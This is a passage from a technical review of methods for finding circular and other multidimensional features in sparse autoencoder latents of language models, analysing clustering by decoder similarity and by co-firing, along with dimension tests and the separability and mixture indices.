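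This was an easy test. The circles never occurred together, the other six dimensions were empty, there were no discrete features to interfere with the clustering, and the algorithm received the correct number of clusters. The test also does not address the argument about connected components, although the graph method would probably have succeeded too. Latents from different circles have cosines near 0, whereas neighbours among 15 evenly spaced latents on a circle have a cosine of 0.91, so almost any positive cutoff would have worked.

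For GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues grouped the roughly 25,000 latents of a published layer 7 SAE into 1,000 clusters, averaging about 25 latents each. They inspected about 500 clusters by plotting their restricted reconstructions on the first four principal components, and found the circles of weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century. Eric Michaud, a co-author, later listed a dozen clusters that he thought might have interesting structure. Besides weekdays, months and years, they include one that orders numbers by value, one that separates "left" from "right", and one that orders the dashes in number ranges by the first number. He found most of the others unremarkable.

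Michaud also explains that they chose the 500 by ranking all 1,000 clusters by the average cosine similarity between members and plotting the top half. This ranking places flat rings low, because the average cosine between the members of an evenly spaced flat ring of n vectors is −1/(n − 1). For a ring of seven this is −0.17, which is lower than for seven unrelated vectors. With a shared component of a² = 0.5, the average rises to 0.42. The inspection was therefore much more likely to find rings with a strong shared component, like the cones that Engels and colleagues describe, than flat ones. Michaud's team did compute irreducibility scores for all 1,000 clusters, so they could still have noticed a flat ring in the lower half from its score.

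The similarity measure may have a similar bias. Engels and colleagues used angular similarity, which *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) defines as

1 − arccos(c)/π

where c is the cosine. It equals 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0.5 for perpendicular vectors and 0 for opposite ones. In a flat ring of seven, a latent has an average similarity of 0.43 to the other six, but 0.5 to any latent perpendicular to the ring. If Engels and colleagues used this formula, average similarity cannot explain why the two synthetic circles separated so cleanly, and the finer pattern of similarities must have done the work. Ignoring the sign of the cosine would remove the difficulty, because opposite vectors would then count as similar. With a shared component of a² = 0.5, the average similarity within the ring rises to 0.65 even without that change.

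### The nearest-neighbour graph for Mistral 7B

The Mistral 7B dictionaries contain 65,536 latents each, so the similarity matrix has about 4.3 billion entries, seven times as many as for GPT-2. Engels and colleagues found spectral clustering difficult at this size and used a simpler graph-based method for the layer 8 SAE. They connected each latent to the k = 2 latents with the most similar decoder vectors, ignored the direction of the connections, deleted edges with a cosine below 0.5, and took the connected components as clusters. This gave about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 latents. They inspected about 2,000 of these and found the weekday and month circles again, but no other obviously irreducible feature.

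Keeping an edge only if it is among the two closest for at least one of its ends reduces chaining. In an evenly spaced ring, two edges per latent are just enough to connect each latent to the ones on either side. But the limit causes problems when a dictionary contains near-copies. Suppose an SAE has three almost identical latents for each day of the week. Each latent's two nearest neighbours are then its own copies, so no edge connects Monday to Tuesday, and the ring breaks up into seven clusters of three. Raising the limit to three neighbours would reconnect the ring, but it would break up again if the SAE had a fourth copy for each day.

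Engels and colleagues tested how much the settings matter by varying k from 2 to 4 and the cutoff over 21 values from 0.10 to 1.00. For each combination, they found the cluster with the highest Jaccard similarity to their original weekday cluster. Jaccard similarity is the number of latents in both clusters divided by the number in at least one. Changing k made little difference, but the results fell into three regimes as the cutoff changed.

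- At low cutoffs, the weekday latents disappear into one giant cluster.
- At intermediate cutoffs, the weekday cluster is identifiable.
- At high cutoffs, it breaks apart, and eventually every latent is on its own.

Engels and colleagues consider the intermediate regime reasonably stable. However, the reference cluster comes from the setting k = 2 and cutoff 0.5, so that setting matches it perfectly by construction. The experiment shows that nearby settings produce much the same cluster, but not that the cluster contains the right latents. It also covers only the weekdays, and other rings may need other cutoffs. A flat ring of five appears only at cutoffs below 0.31, and if the giant cluster has already formed by then, no single cutoff can isolate the ring.

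Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, ran both clustering methods on GPT-2 small to divide the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces, each carrying one kind of information. They built these subspaces from the restricted reconstructions of the clusters. They tried values of k from 2 to 32 with the same 21 cutoffs, and kept the 16 combinations that gave between 5 and 200 clusters in every layer tested. None of these produced a usable division. The graph method usually gave a few big clusters and many tiny ones, as expected from chaining. But the limit of 200 excludes fine clusterings like the 2,700 clusters for Mistral 7B, so the result mainly shows that the graph method is unsuitable for coarse divisions.

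Spectral clustering with 10 to 100 clusters did better. Huang and Hahn tested each division into subspaces by replacing the content of one subspace at a time with its content on a different prompt, then used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect on the model's output was in a few subspaces. The coefficient is 0 when every subspace has the same effect and approaches 1 when a single subspace accounts for all of it. The best spectral clusterings averaged 0.56, compared with 0.21 to 0.38 for random directions and other simple baselines, and 0.71 for Huang and Hahn's own method, which does not use an SAE. Clusters of similar decoder vectors therefore capture something about how GPT-2 organises information, but this result does not show that any of them is a manifold.

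### Clustering by shared subspace

k-subspace clustering can group perpendicular decoder vectors, which have a cosine of 0 but still lie in a common plane. It replaces the centres of k-means with planes or higher-dimensional subspaces. It assigns each decoder vector to the subspace where its projection is longest, refits each subspace to its current members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. A flat ring of five vectors, which a cosine cutoff of 0.5 splits, fits a plane exactly, as do two pairs of opposite vectors on perpendicular axes.

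The outcome depends on the starting spaces. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) chose them with column-pivoted QR, which Damle and colleagues had proposed for the final step of spectral clustering. The procedure picks one vector, subtracts from every other vector its component along that pick, picks the longest remainder, and repeats. A vector at angle θ to the first pick keeps sin θ of its length. In a flat ring of twelve evenly spaced vectors, the nearest neighbours of the first pick shrink to half their length, while the two vectors at right angles to it keep their full length and may be picked next. After two picks from the ring, nothing is left of the other ten vectors, so a flat ring can supply at most two of the starting directions.

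Damle and colleagues justify the procedure by noting that, after the spectral step, each cluster lies in a narrow cone around its own direction and the cones are perpendicular. They warn that the procedure does not replace the usual ways of starting k-means on other kinds of data. Decoder vectors around a flat ring do not form a narrow cone, and if the ring receives two starting directions, it may end up in two clusters. But Levinson uses the procedure only to choose a starting point, and reports that the algorithm converged much better from there than from a random start.

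Levinson applied the method to an SAE with 16,384 latents for layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, once with 512 clusters and once with 768, to find simplexes (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts). Thirteen clusters of 4 to 26 latents passed the screening for that shape.

Levinson also tested the method on a small transformer trained on sequences that combined five independent hidden processes. This was a harder test than the two circles, because every token carried information about all five. With six clusters, each process matched a different cluster, and the sixth contained noise. A linear prediction from the matching cluster explained 31% to 89% of the variance in an ideal observer's beliefs about the process, with an average of 61%. These figures come from the best of many settings, and choosing that setting required knowing the right answer.

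The method fits small groups too easily. Any two vectors lie in a plane and any three in a three-dimensional space, so a good fit means little unless a cluster has many more members than its subspace has dimensions. The algorithm also assigns every latent to a cluster. In Gemma 2 9B, 512 three-dimensional spaces would cover at most 1,536 of the 3,584 dimensions, and latents that point mostly outside them would still go to whichever cluster fits best.

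None of these algorithms uses data on when latents fire. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) instead groups latents by how much the firing of one reveals about the firing of another, which gave 814 clusters. Bhalla and colleagues also prefer firing patterns to decoder directions. However, Michaud says that grouping latents by how often they fire together yielded no interesting clusters in the experiments on circular features.

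## When latents on one manifold do not point in similar directions

Clustering by cosine similarity can find a manifold only if its latents point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that latents that capture a manifold together may instead be nearly perpendicular, and that latents on adjacent regions need not have similar decoder vectors if the regions do not overlap. In their view, latents belong to the same manifold because of when they fire, not because of the directions of their decoder vectors.

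### Perpendicular latents and separate regions

Two latents can capture a circle with perpendicular decoder vectors, so latents on one manifold need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues' sufficient condition for capture requires absolute cosines below 1/(2k − 1), where k is the embedding dimension. This limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions. In a dictionary that meets this condition, grouping latents by a cosine cutoff of 0.5 would leave each latent in its own group.

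Whether neighbouring tiles have similar decoder vectors depends on how many latents fire at once. If only one latent fires at each point on a circle and the reconstruction error is a tenth, neighbouring decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. If the offset is zero, the same bound holds for a manifold of any shape, because each of two neighbouring latents must be able to reconstruct any point on the border between their regions alone.

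The argument fails when several latents fire together, because then only their sum has to point in the right direction. Two latents at 60° on either side of a point reconstruct it exactly with an activation of 1 each, although their cosine is −0.5. The L1 penalty for this pair is twice that for a single latent pointing directly at the point. TopK adds no penalty as long as its limit allows both latents to be active.

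A general latent can also represent the component that more specific latents would otherwise share. A cosine cutoff of 0.5 keeps a ring of five decoder vectors together if they share a large enough component. If a separate latent represents that component instead, the five vectors form a flat ring, which the cutoff splits. The TopK SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B allow between 64 and 256 active latents per token, which is more than enough for a general latent to be active alongside specific ones.

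### Five similarity measures on nine latents

Bhalla and colleagues tested their argument on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using the manifolds for colours, days of the week and temperature. For each manifold they took the three latents that ranked highest in a supervised selection, which gave nine latents and 36 pairs. They compared five measures of similarity between latents.

- *Decoder cosine* is the cosine similarity of the two decoder vectors.
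- *Conditional co-activation* is the probability that one latent fires, given that the other does.
- *Pearson correlation* measures whether the sizes of the two activations rise and fall together.
- *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) is the logarithm of how often the two latents fire together, divided by how often they would do so if they were independent.
- *Ising coupling* measures how strongly the two latents' firing is linked once the model has taken all the other latents into account.

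Each measure gives a nine-by-nine grid of similarities between latents. If latents from the same manifold are placed next to each other, their pairs form three blocks along the diagonal. A measure has block structure if similarities are high inside these blocks and low elsewhere. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation produced the clearest blocks, while decoder cosine and Pearson correlation showed none. Bhalla and colleagues do not say whether PMI showed them.

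Pearson correlation fails even though it uses only activations, so whether a measure uses firing or direction does not by itself explain which measures fail. Two ideal cases show what each measure can detect. Suppose a circle is present on 1% of inputs. In the first case, two latents capture it with activations 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ. In the second, 24 latents tile it and never fire together.

| Measure | Two latents that capture the circle | Neighbours among 24 exclusive tiles |
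|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | 0 | 0.97 |
| Conditional co-activation | 1 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation, all inputs | 0.66 | just below 0 |
| Pearson correlation, circle inputs only | 0 | −0.04 |
| PMI (base 2) | 6.6 | negative without limit |
| Ising coupling | large and positive | large and negative |

Pearson correlation can miss latents that constantly fire together if it is computed only on inputs from the manifold. Conditional co-activation is 0 for tiles that never fire together and close to 0 for unrelated latents that rarely fire, so it barely distinguishes the two. Since it gave clear blocks in Llama, the three latents on each manifold must often fire together, and the experiment tested only that kind of latent. For fine tiles that fire one at a time, decoder cosine would work well and conditional co-activation would fail.

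The choice of latents may also have biased the results against decoder cosine. In their restricted reconstructions, Bhalla and colleagues pick the latent whose decoder vector explains the most variance, remove the data's projection onto that vector, and repeat. On a circle, a latent 30° from the first pick explains only a quarter as much of the remaining variance as a latent at right angles to it. If the nine latents were chosen this way, their decoder vectors would probably be dissimilar even if the manifold had many similar ones.

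Bhalla and colleagues also plotted the colour and weekday manifolds in several ways, using only three chosen latents for each. Projecting the model's activations onto the span of the three decoder vectors reproduced the continuous shape most faithfully, better than plotting the latents' activations. The decoder vectors were so useful for displaying each manifold, even though their cosine similarities had not identified the latents as a group.

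### Direct and indirect dependence

The Ising model ignores the size of activations. It gives each latent a state sᵢ, which is +1 if the latent fires and −1 if it does not, and assigns every pattern of states the probability

p(s) = (1/Z) exp( Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ )

The field hᵢ adjusts for how often latent i fires, Jᵢⱼ is the coupling between latents i and j, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With only two latents, the coupling is

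J = ¼ ln [ P(both fire) · P(neither fires) ÷ ( P(only the first) · P(only the second) ) ]

which is zero exactly when they are independent. With more latents, Jᵢⱼ is zero exactly when i and j are independent *given the states of all the others*.

For example, suppose a general date latent fires on 10% of tokens. When it fires, a weekday latent and a month latent each fire with probability 0.3, independently of each other. When it does not, each fires with probability 0.001, again independently. The weekday and month latents then fire together about nine times as often as they would by chance, so a search based on raw co-activation would link them. But their Ising coupling is zero, because the date latent accounts for the whole association.

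Taking other latents into account can also reveal that tiles exclude each other. If 1% of a million inputs contain a circle with 24 tiles, two tiles that fire independently across all inputs would fire together only 0.17 times on average, so never seeing them together is no evidence of exclusion. But if a general latent marks the 10,000 inputs that contain the circle, two tiles that are independent within that set would fire together about 17 times on average. Finding no joint firings is then strong evidence of exclusion.

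For normally distributed variables, the inverse covariance matrix serves the same purpose as the couplings. Bhalla and colleagues reject it because SAE activations are mostly zero and never negative.

The Ising model can adjust only for latents in the dictionary, so if a topic that no latent represents makes two latents fire, a misleading coupling remains between them. The theorem that links zero couplings to independence also requires every firing pattern to have nonzero probability. A TopK SAE violates this requirement because it allows at most k latents to fire, which rules out most patterns. BatchTopK is less restrictive because it limits only the average number of active latents over a batch.

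### From couplings to candidate manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues turn the couplings into groups of latents in four steps.

1. Record which latents fire on each input.
2. Estimate the fields and couplings. Computing Z exactly would mean adding up every possible pattern, so they maximise the *pseudo-likelihood* instead. This means choosing the values that best predict each latent's state from the states of all the others, with a regularisation term to limit overfitting.
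3. Apply the Louvain algorithm to the absolute values of the couplings. Louvain divides a network into communities whose internal links are stronger than chance would predict. Taking absolute values allows latents that exclude each other to join the same community.
4. Run PCA on the activations of each community and look for a spectral gap, which is a sharp drop in variance after the first few components. A gap suggests that the group has a low-dimensional structure.

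The check in the fourth step can succeed only if neighbouring latents overlap, so it fails on clean tilings. If 24 latents fire strictly one at a time and equally often, their activations vary by the same amount in 23 perpendicular directions, so the variance does not drop after the first few.

On the 48 synthetic manifolds, the couplings matched the true groups most clearly when the limit on active latents per input was about 8 to 16. The blocks were weak at lower limits, where manifolds shared latents, and broke into fragments at higher ones.

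For Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues used a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents, of which 64 fire per input on average. They recovered communities for temperature, colours and political bias, but do not list the weekdays among them. They also found a manifold they had not looked for, which tracks uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text, so the method can suggest new candidates. However, they do not report how many communities failed the spectral-gap check or how often an arbitrary group of latents would pass it. They call this kind of recovery possible but unreliable, since many latents respond to several things at once.

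Grouping latents by when they fire can also be far too coarse. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs with 4,608 latents per layer on Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. He linked latents by PMI and grouped them using the Leiden algorithm, a relative of Louvain. Each layer split into only 6 to 12 groups, which together contained at least 96% of the latents in use. The groups corresponded to broad themes such as cell division or immune signalling and averaged several hundred latents, so they would not isolate a manifold with only a dozen.

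### Months and colours as atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, show that one can find a manifold without using decoder vectors. They studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They picked twelve month-related latents from an SAE with 131,072 latents, trained on Google's gemini-embedding-2, and ran the SAE on all 366 dates, written as a month and a day. They then applied PCA to the resulting 366 × 12 table of activations. They did the same with eight colour latents and 374 hex codes for strong colours. In both cases, the activations reproduced manifold structure visible in the model's embeddings.

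This form of PCA gives every latent its own axis, as if all the decoder vectors were perpendicular. Any shape in the result must therefore come from latents firing on the same inputs. Suppose each of twelve month latents has activation 1 in its own month and c in the two adjacent months. If c is 0, the twelve months are equally far apart, the variance is spread evenly over eleven components, and the months don't form a circle. If c is 0.5, the first two components account for half the variance, and the months form a ring in calendar order.

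The result proves that a ring does not require similar decoder vectors. It does not show that the month latents have dissimilar decoder vectors, because PCA on activations would look the same whether the cosines between those vectors were 0 or 0.9. The result is also an existence proof, since Peng and colleagues chose the latents and filtered the colours by exploratory inspection.

The reported decoder cosines are for latents that respond to words beginning with "a" and with pairs of letters such as "ab" or "ap". The median cosine among 22 such latents fell from 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in one with 131,072. Two random directions in this space typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.018. But these prefixes are discrete categories, with no continuum between them. The limit on active latents also doubled from 64 to 128, so the larger dictionary may not be the only cause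 of the fall.

Peng and colleagues explain the fall by proposing that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of *atomic features*, or atoms, each with its own direction. An SAE that is too small, or that allows too few active latents, learns "molecules", which are mixtures of atoms. In an SAE with 2,048 latents, for instance, the decoder vector for "ab" is roughly 0.85 times the "ab" atom plus 0.36 times the "a" atom, and the one for "ap" is a similar mixture. If the atoms are perpendicular, the shared "a" part alone adds about 0.12 to the cosine similarity between the two decoder vectors. On this account, clusters of similar decoder vectors suggest that the SAE is too small, and the similarity should largely disappear once the SAE is big enough to learn the atoms separately.

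A shared atom could explain why seven weekday latents end up in one cluster, but not why Monday would be closer to Tuesday than to Thursday, because it raises all the cosines equally. In the atomic account, the order of the days has to come from the activations or from further similarities between the atoms.

The theory also rules out tiling a flat circle with three or more latents when k, the number of latents that may be active, is at least 2. Its definition of a dictionary requires that no combination of up to 2k decoder vectors comes close to cancelling out, but any three vectors in a plane have a combination that cancels exactly. The twelve month latents would need twelve independent directions. One could test this by checking whether their decoder vectors span twelve dimensions or lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace.

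Michaud and colleagues' work suggests the opposite trend. If a larger SAE uses more latents to tile the same manifold, neighbouring decoder vectors should become more similar as the dictionary grows, whereas they should become less similar if the latents are atoms. Tracking the month latents through SAEs of increasing size, with a suitable limit on active latents for each, would help decide between the two accounts. The prefix latents cannot distinguish them, because Michaud and colleagues also expect discrete features to need only one latent each.

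### Why cosine similarity still found the weekdays

Engels and colleagues found weekday and month clusters in both GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B using only the cosine similarities between decoder vectors, so latents on some real manifolds do point in similar directions. But a search by cosine similarity returns only groups whose members are similar, so these results cannot show how common such manifolds are. They say they do not know why they found so few interpretable multidimensional features. One explanation they consider is that their clustering method was too weak to find the others.

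Differences between the SAEs could also affect how similar the latents' directions are. The penalty in the Mistral SAE favours codes in which one latent supplies most of the activation, and such a latent has to point almost directly at the inputs it represents. The BatchTopK SAE for Llama has no penalty on the size of activations. It is also smaller relative to the model, with 8 latents per dimension of the activation space, compared with 16 for Mistral and 32 for GPT-2. If this leaves fewer latents on each manifold, the gaps between neighbouring latents would be wider.

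SAE type alone probably does not determine whether latents on one manifold point in similar directions. Dalili and Mahdavi trained ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on a synthetic circle and helix, and all three types learned latents that respond to limited regions. Width alone does not explain it either, because the prefix latents of Peng and colleagues were least similar in their widest SAE, which has about 43 latents per dimension. How the latents were selected may matter more. Engels and colleagues selected groups of latents for their similarity, whereas Bhalla and colleagues' selection method may favour dissimilar ones.

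Other studies of real dictionaries suggest that direction and meaning are related, but not closely enough to support the first premise. *Llama Scope* (2024) examines SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bhalla and colleagues used. The study started from a latent for historical disasters and collected 36 latents with similar decoder vectors from three SAEs. All of them concerned wars, pandemics or other harmful events, so latents that point in similar directions tend to have related meanings. The first premise requires the converse, that latents with related meanings point in similar directions, and the study did not test this.

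Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, tested whether latents that fire together also point in similar directions, using a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 2B. They clustered the latents once by decoder cosine and once by whether they fired within the same 256 tokens of text. The two clusterings agreed more than expected by chance, by 954 standard deviations. This figure measures how certain the link is rather than how strong it is. The clusters were also enormous. With two clusters, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. Finding that such large groups occupy different parts of the space does not help to separate a dozen month latents from their neighbours.

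Measuring co-occurrence over the 256-token window could link exclusive tiles. Latents for Monday and Tuesday may never fire on the same word, but they will often fire in the same passage, so they would count as related even if their decoder vectors were perpendicular.

As another remedy, Engels and colleagues propose linking two latents by the larger of their decoder cosine and the Jaccard similarity between the sets of inputs on which they fire. This would work well in the two ideal cases above, since the latents that capture a circle have a Jaccard similarity of 1 and neighbouring tiles have a cosine of 0.97. It would still miss a coarse tiling in which only one latent fires at a time, such as a flat ring of five, because neighbours would have a low cosine and a Jaccard similarity of 0.

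## Testing whether a cluster is a curve, a circle or a surface

Once a search has grouped latents by direction or by firing, the second premise requires the group to describe a low-dimensional shape. Researchers can look for the shape in the decoder vectors, in the restricted reconstructions, or in the model's activations projected onto the span of the decoder vectors. A ring means something different in each of these three sets of points, even though they can look alike on a plot.

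### Three clouds of points

A cluster of seven weekday latents, for example, gives a cloud of only seven decoder vectors. If they form a ring, this shows that the SAE has learned directions arranged in a circle, but it doesn't show when the latents fire. Even a latent that never fires contributes a point to the cloud.

The cloud of restricted reconstructions has one point for each token on which at least one of the seven latents fires. Each point is a sum of decoder vectors with non-negative weights. If the latents fire one at a time, every point lies on one of seven rays from the origin. A ring of decoder vectors then guarantees a ring of reconstructions, so the reconstructions add no information about the shape. If neighbouring latents fire together, their sums fill the gaps between the rays. If latents on opposite sides fire together, their contributions to the ring cancel and the point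 lands in the middle, so an empty middle is evidence that opposite latents do not fire together.

The projected activations do not depend on the encoder, so a ring in them is a property of the model, seen in the directions that the SAE picked out. Engels and colleagues made this check in Mistral 7B with 49 calendar problems such as "Two days from Monday is". They projected the layer 8 activations onto the plane in which the weekday cluster's reconstructions form a ring. The activations also formed a clear circle there, so the encoder did not create the ring. But the projection does not depend on how many latents there are or how they divide the circle, because two latents that capture a circle span the same plane as 24 latents that tile it.

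The weekday and colour plots that Bhalla and colleagues made from three latents per manifold include four views.

- PCA of the model's activations served as the reference. The weekday activations came from 420 sentences that give a time and a day, and the colour activations from about 900 hex codes.
- PCA of the activations after projection onto the span of the three decoder vectors.
- PCA of the restricted reconstructions from the three latents.
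- The three latents' activations as coordinates, without any decoder vectors.

The projection matched the reference best, perhaps partly because of how the latents were chosen. If each decoder vector was chosen for the variance it explained, the selection rule was nearly the same as PCA's. The projection is a good way to see what a manifold looks like, but the two less faithful views matter more for tiling because they show what the latents themselves contribute.

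### Counting dimensions

In the PCA spectrum of a flat ring, the first two variances are equal and the rest are zero. Real clouds have some variance in every direction, so researchers look for a spectral gap instead, but they have not agreed on how large it must be.

The result also depends on whether the point cloud is made of activations or reconstructions. When 24 latents tile a circle and fire one at a time, their activations show no gap, but their restricted reconstructions lie in a plane because multiplying each activation by its decoder vector puts the points back on the ring. The gap is therefore more useful for testing reconstructions than activations.

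Projected activations tend to have more dimensions than the variable alone needs. Dalili and Mahdavi needed 14 principal components to explain 90% of the variance in GPT-2 activations from controlled prompts with temporal terms, and 33 for prompts with geographical terms. Ten components were enough for SAE reconstructions of temporal features, which came from a separate sample of web text. Raw activations also reflect other differences between prompts, so their spectrum gives at best an upper limit on the feature's dimension.

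For decoder vectors, Dalili and Mahdavi's median ratios of cluster size to PCA dimension (at 80% of the variance) were 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral 7B. For comparison, consider a cluster with no ring, in which every pair of vectors has the same cosine. Whatever the value of that cosine, the variance is spread equally over one dimension fewer than there are vectors, which gives a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5. The Mistral median is only slightly higher, so the typical Mistral cluster has little more structure than a set of equally similar vectors.

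A flat ring of seven vectors scores 3.5 and one of twelve scores 6, well above both medians. But a low ratio doesn't rule out a ring, since a ring of four scores only 2. Twelve vectors on the closed curve that winds through three perpendicular planes have their variance split equally among six directions, so they need five components and score 2.4. A high ratio can also mislead, because the ratio grows with cluster size. A hundred vectors spread evenly over 20 dimensions need 16 components and score 6.25, more than the ring of twelve. The test therefore also has to check that the number of components is small.

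A circle, a filled disc and a round cloud that is densest in the middle can all produce a perfect PCA spectrum with two equal values, so the spectrum alone does not identify a circle. PCA measures the embedding dimension, which is 2 for both a circle and a disc. They differ in intrinsic dimension, which is 1 for the circle and 2 for the disc.

One way to estimate the intrinsic dimension is to count how many points lie within a small distance of a given point, then double the distance and count again. The number roughly doubles on a curve and roughly quadruples on a surface. In a ring of 24 evenly spaced vectors, each vector has four others within 30° and eight within 60°. In a ring of seven, the nearest neighbours are 51° away, so a small distance contains no neighbours to count.

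### Intensity and the cone

PCA often puts the ring after an intensity direction because the decoder vectors share a component, of length a, along the axis of the cone. A reconstruction with intensity s at angle θ has the coordinates

s · (a, √(1 − a²) cos θ, √(1 − a²) sin θ)

If all angles are equally common and intensity does not depend on the angle, the variance is a² Var(s) along the axis and (1 − a²) E[s²]/2 along each of the two directions in the plane, where E[s²] is the average of s².

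The axis is the first component when it has the largest variance. For a² = 0.8, this happens once the standard deviation of the intensity exceeds about 38% of its mean. For a² = 0.5, the standard deviation has to exceed the mean, and if a² is 1/3 or less, the axis is never the first component. Intensities can easily vary this much because the cloud includes every token on which one of the latents fires even faintly.

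In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues found the weekday and month rings in components 2 and 3, and the years of the twentieth century in components 3 and 4. A plot of only the first two components of a cone would show it from the side, as a filled triangle. The cone looks like a disc when viewed along its axis, with strong activations at the rim and weak ones near the centre. Dividing every point by its length, as Modell and colleagues do, removes differences in intensity and turns the cone back into a ring.

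### The separability and mixture indices

Thousands of clusters are too many to check by looking at plots, so Engels and colleagues devised two numerical tests. These tests check whether a feature is irreducible, meaning that it does not break up into simpler features. They do not check whether it forms a circle. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet either of two conditions.

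- *Separable*: a and b are statistically independent. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places, which often occur together but vary separately.
- *Mixture*: the points come from two sources that are never active together, one of which has fewer dimensions than the whole. In a plane, this means that a fixed share of the points lies on a line or at a single point.

Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so each index measures how close a feature f comes. The separability index is

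S(f) = min I(a; b), where I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) p(b)) ]

The minimum is over all rotations. I is the mutual information, the number of bits of information about one coordinate gained by knowing the other, and it is zero if the two are independent. A low index means that the feature is close to separable. On a circle, the two coordinates have zero correlation, but knowing one narrows the other down to two values, so the mutual information is high at every rotation.

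The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band:

M_ε(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

The maximum is over all directions v and offsets c. The equation v · f + c = 0 describes a line in the plane, and ε sets the width of the band around it relative to the typical distance of the points from the line. A high index means many points lie close to one line, as they would in a mixture.

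To compute S for a cloud in two dimensions, Engels and colleagues centre and rescale the points, clip them to a square of side 6, and divide the square into a 40 by 40 grid. They estimate the mutual information at 1,000 rotation angles from the share of points in each cell, and keep the lowest value. To compute M, they set ε to 0.1 and search for the best band with 10,000 steps of gradient descent. Gradient descent needs a smooth target, so the band starts with soft edges that sharpen during the search. The search may miss the best band, which would make the reported index too low.

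They report both indices for four synthetic clouds and for the GPT-2 weekday cluster. The last column combines the two indices as S × (1 − M), the score they later use for ranking.

| Cloud | S (bits) | M | S × (1 − M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic circle | 2.68 | 0.18 | 2.20 |
| Synthetic reducible feature | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Second reducible feature | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Synthetic feature labelled irreducible | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
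| Weekday cluster, components 2 and 3 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.50 |

One index is not enough to tell whether a feature is reducible. The second reducible feature has an even lower mixture index than the circle, and only its separability index shows that it is reducible. Both values are consistent with a two-dimensional normal distribution, whose coordinates are independent at any rotation once they have the same variance.

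The fourth synthetic cloud is harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues label it irreducible, yet they take its separability index as a sign that it is separable and its mixture index of 0.26 as a sign that it is a mixture. By that standard, the weekday cluster would also be a mixture, since its mixture index is 0.475. They consider the weekdays a likely irreducible feature because the cluster has a higher separability index and a lower mixture index than typical clusters. The indices are therefore useful for ranking clusters, but they have no fixed cutoff.

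### Why seven points raise the mixture index

The weekday reconstructions clump around the ring at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between, and the months clump at the corners of a dodecagon. Clumping raises the mixture index because a line can always pass through two clumps. With seven equally common clumps, the line captures two sevenths of the data, or 0.29. On a perfectly thin continuous circle, the best band lies along the edge and captures about 0.22. The next table gives the values for evenly spaced points with no scatter.

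| Points around the ring | S (bits) | M |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 1.58 | 0.25 |
| Continuous circle | 2.68 (measured) | 0.22 |

So seven clean points would score 0.29, and clumping alone cannot explain the weekday cluster's 0.475. Some of the difference probably comes from weak activations near the centre, because a band through the middle includes them as well as one of the days. Uneven frequencies among the days would also add to the difference. Scatter within each day would explain why S is 0.95 rather than 1.95.

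The table also shows that the separability index can mislead when points form separate clumps. Four clumps at the corners of a square have an index of zero, because at the right rotation each coordinate takes two values independently of the other. A ring of the four seasons with no points between them would score the same. Three clumps at the corners of a triangle score 0.92, almost the same as the real weekday cluster, although a triangle is the standard picture of three mutually exclusive categories. Only the mixture index distinguishes the triangle from the weekdays.

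Small samples also distort S. If 300 points are scattered evenly over a square, their coordinates are independent, but chance differences between grid cells produce an estimate of roughly 1.2 bits. With 1,000 points, the estimate falls to about 0.4 bits. The formula does not correct for this, so a cluster that fires on few tokens can look irreducible by chance.

Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by S × (1 − M). They computed both indices for components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5, and averaged the results over the four planes. This average can detect a ring without knowing in advance which plane it lies in, but a ring that lies in one plane contributes only a quarter of the score. The weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Inspecting clusters in this order would therefore find all three within the first 28, whereas the researchers had inspected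 roughly 500 by eye.

The ranking depends on how one combines the indices, however. When Engels and colleagues instead sorted the clusters once by each index and gave each cluster the better of its two positions, the weekdays and years hardly moved, to 8th and 12th, but the months fell from 28th to 105th. At most 100 clusters can be in the top 50 of at least one list, so the months were not in the top 50 on either index, and their 28th place came from scoring fairly well on both. Engels and colleagues also do not know whether the other high-scoring clusters contain multidimensional features that they failed to interpret. The ranks therefore show that the indices can recover known rings, but not how often a high score indicates a real multidimensional feature.

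### Loops and voids

Unlike either index, persistent homology tests for the hole that defines a circle. It builds a network from the points and checks for holes as the network grows.

1. Choose a distance r and join every pair of points that are no further apart than r.
2. Fill in the triangle between any three points that are all joined to one another, and the solid between any four.
3. Increase r from zero, and record the distance at which each hole appears and the distance at which it fills in.

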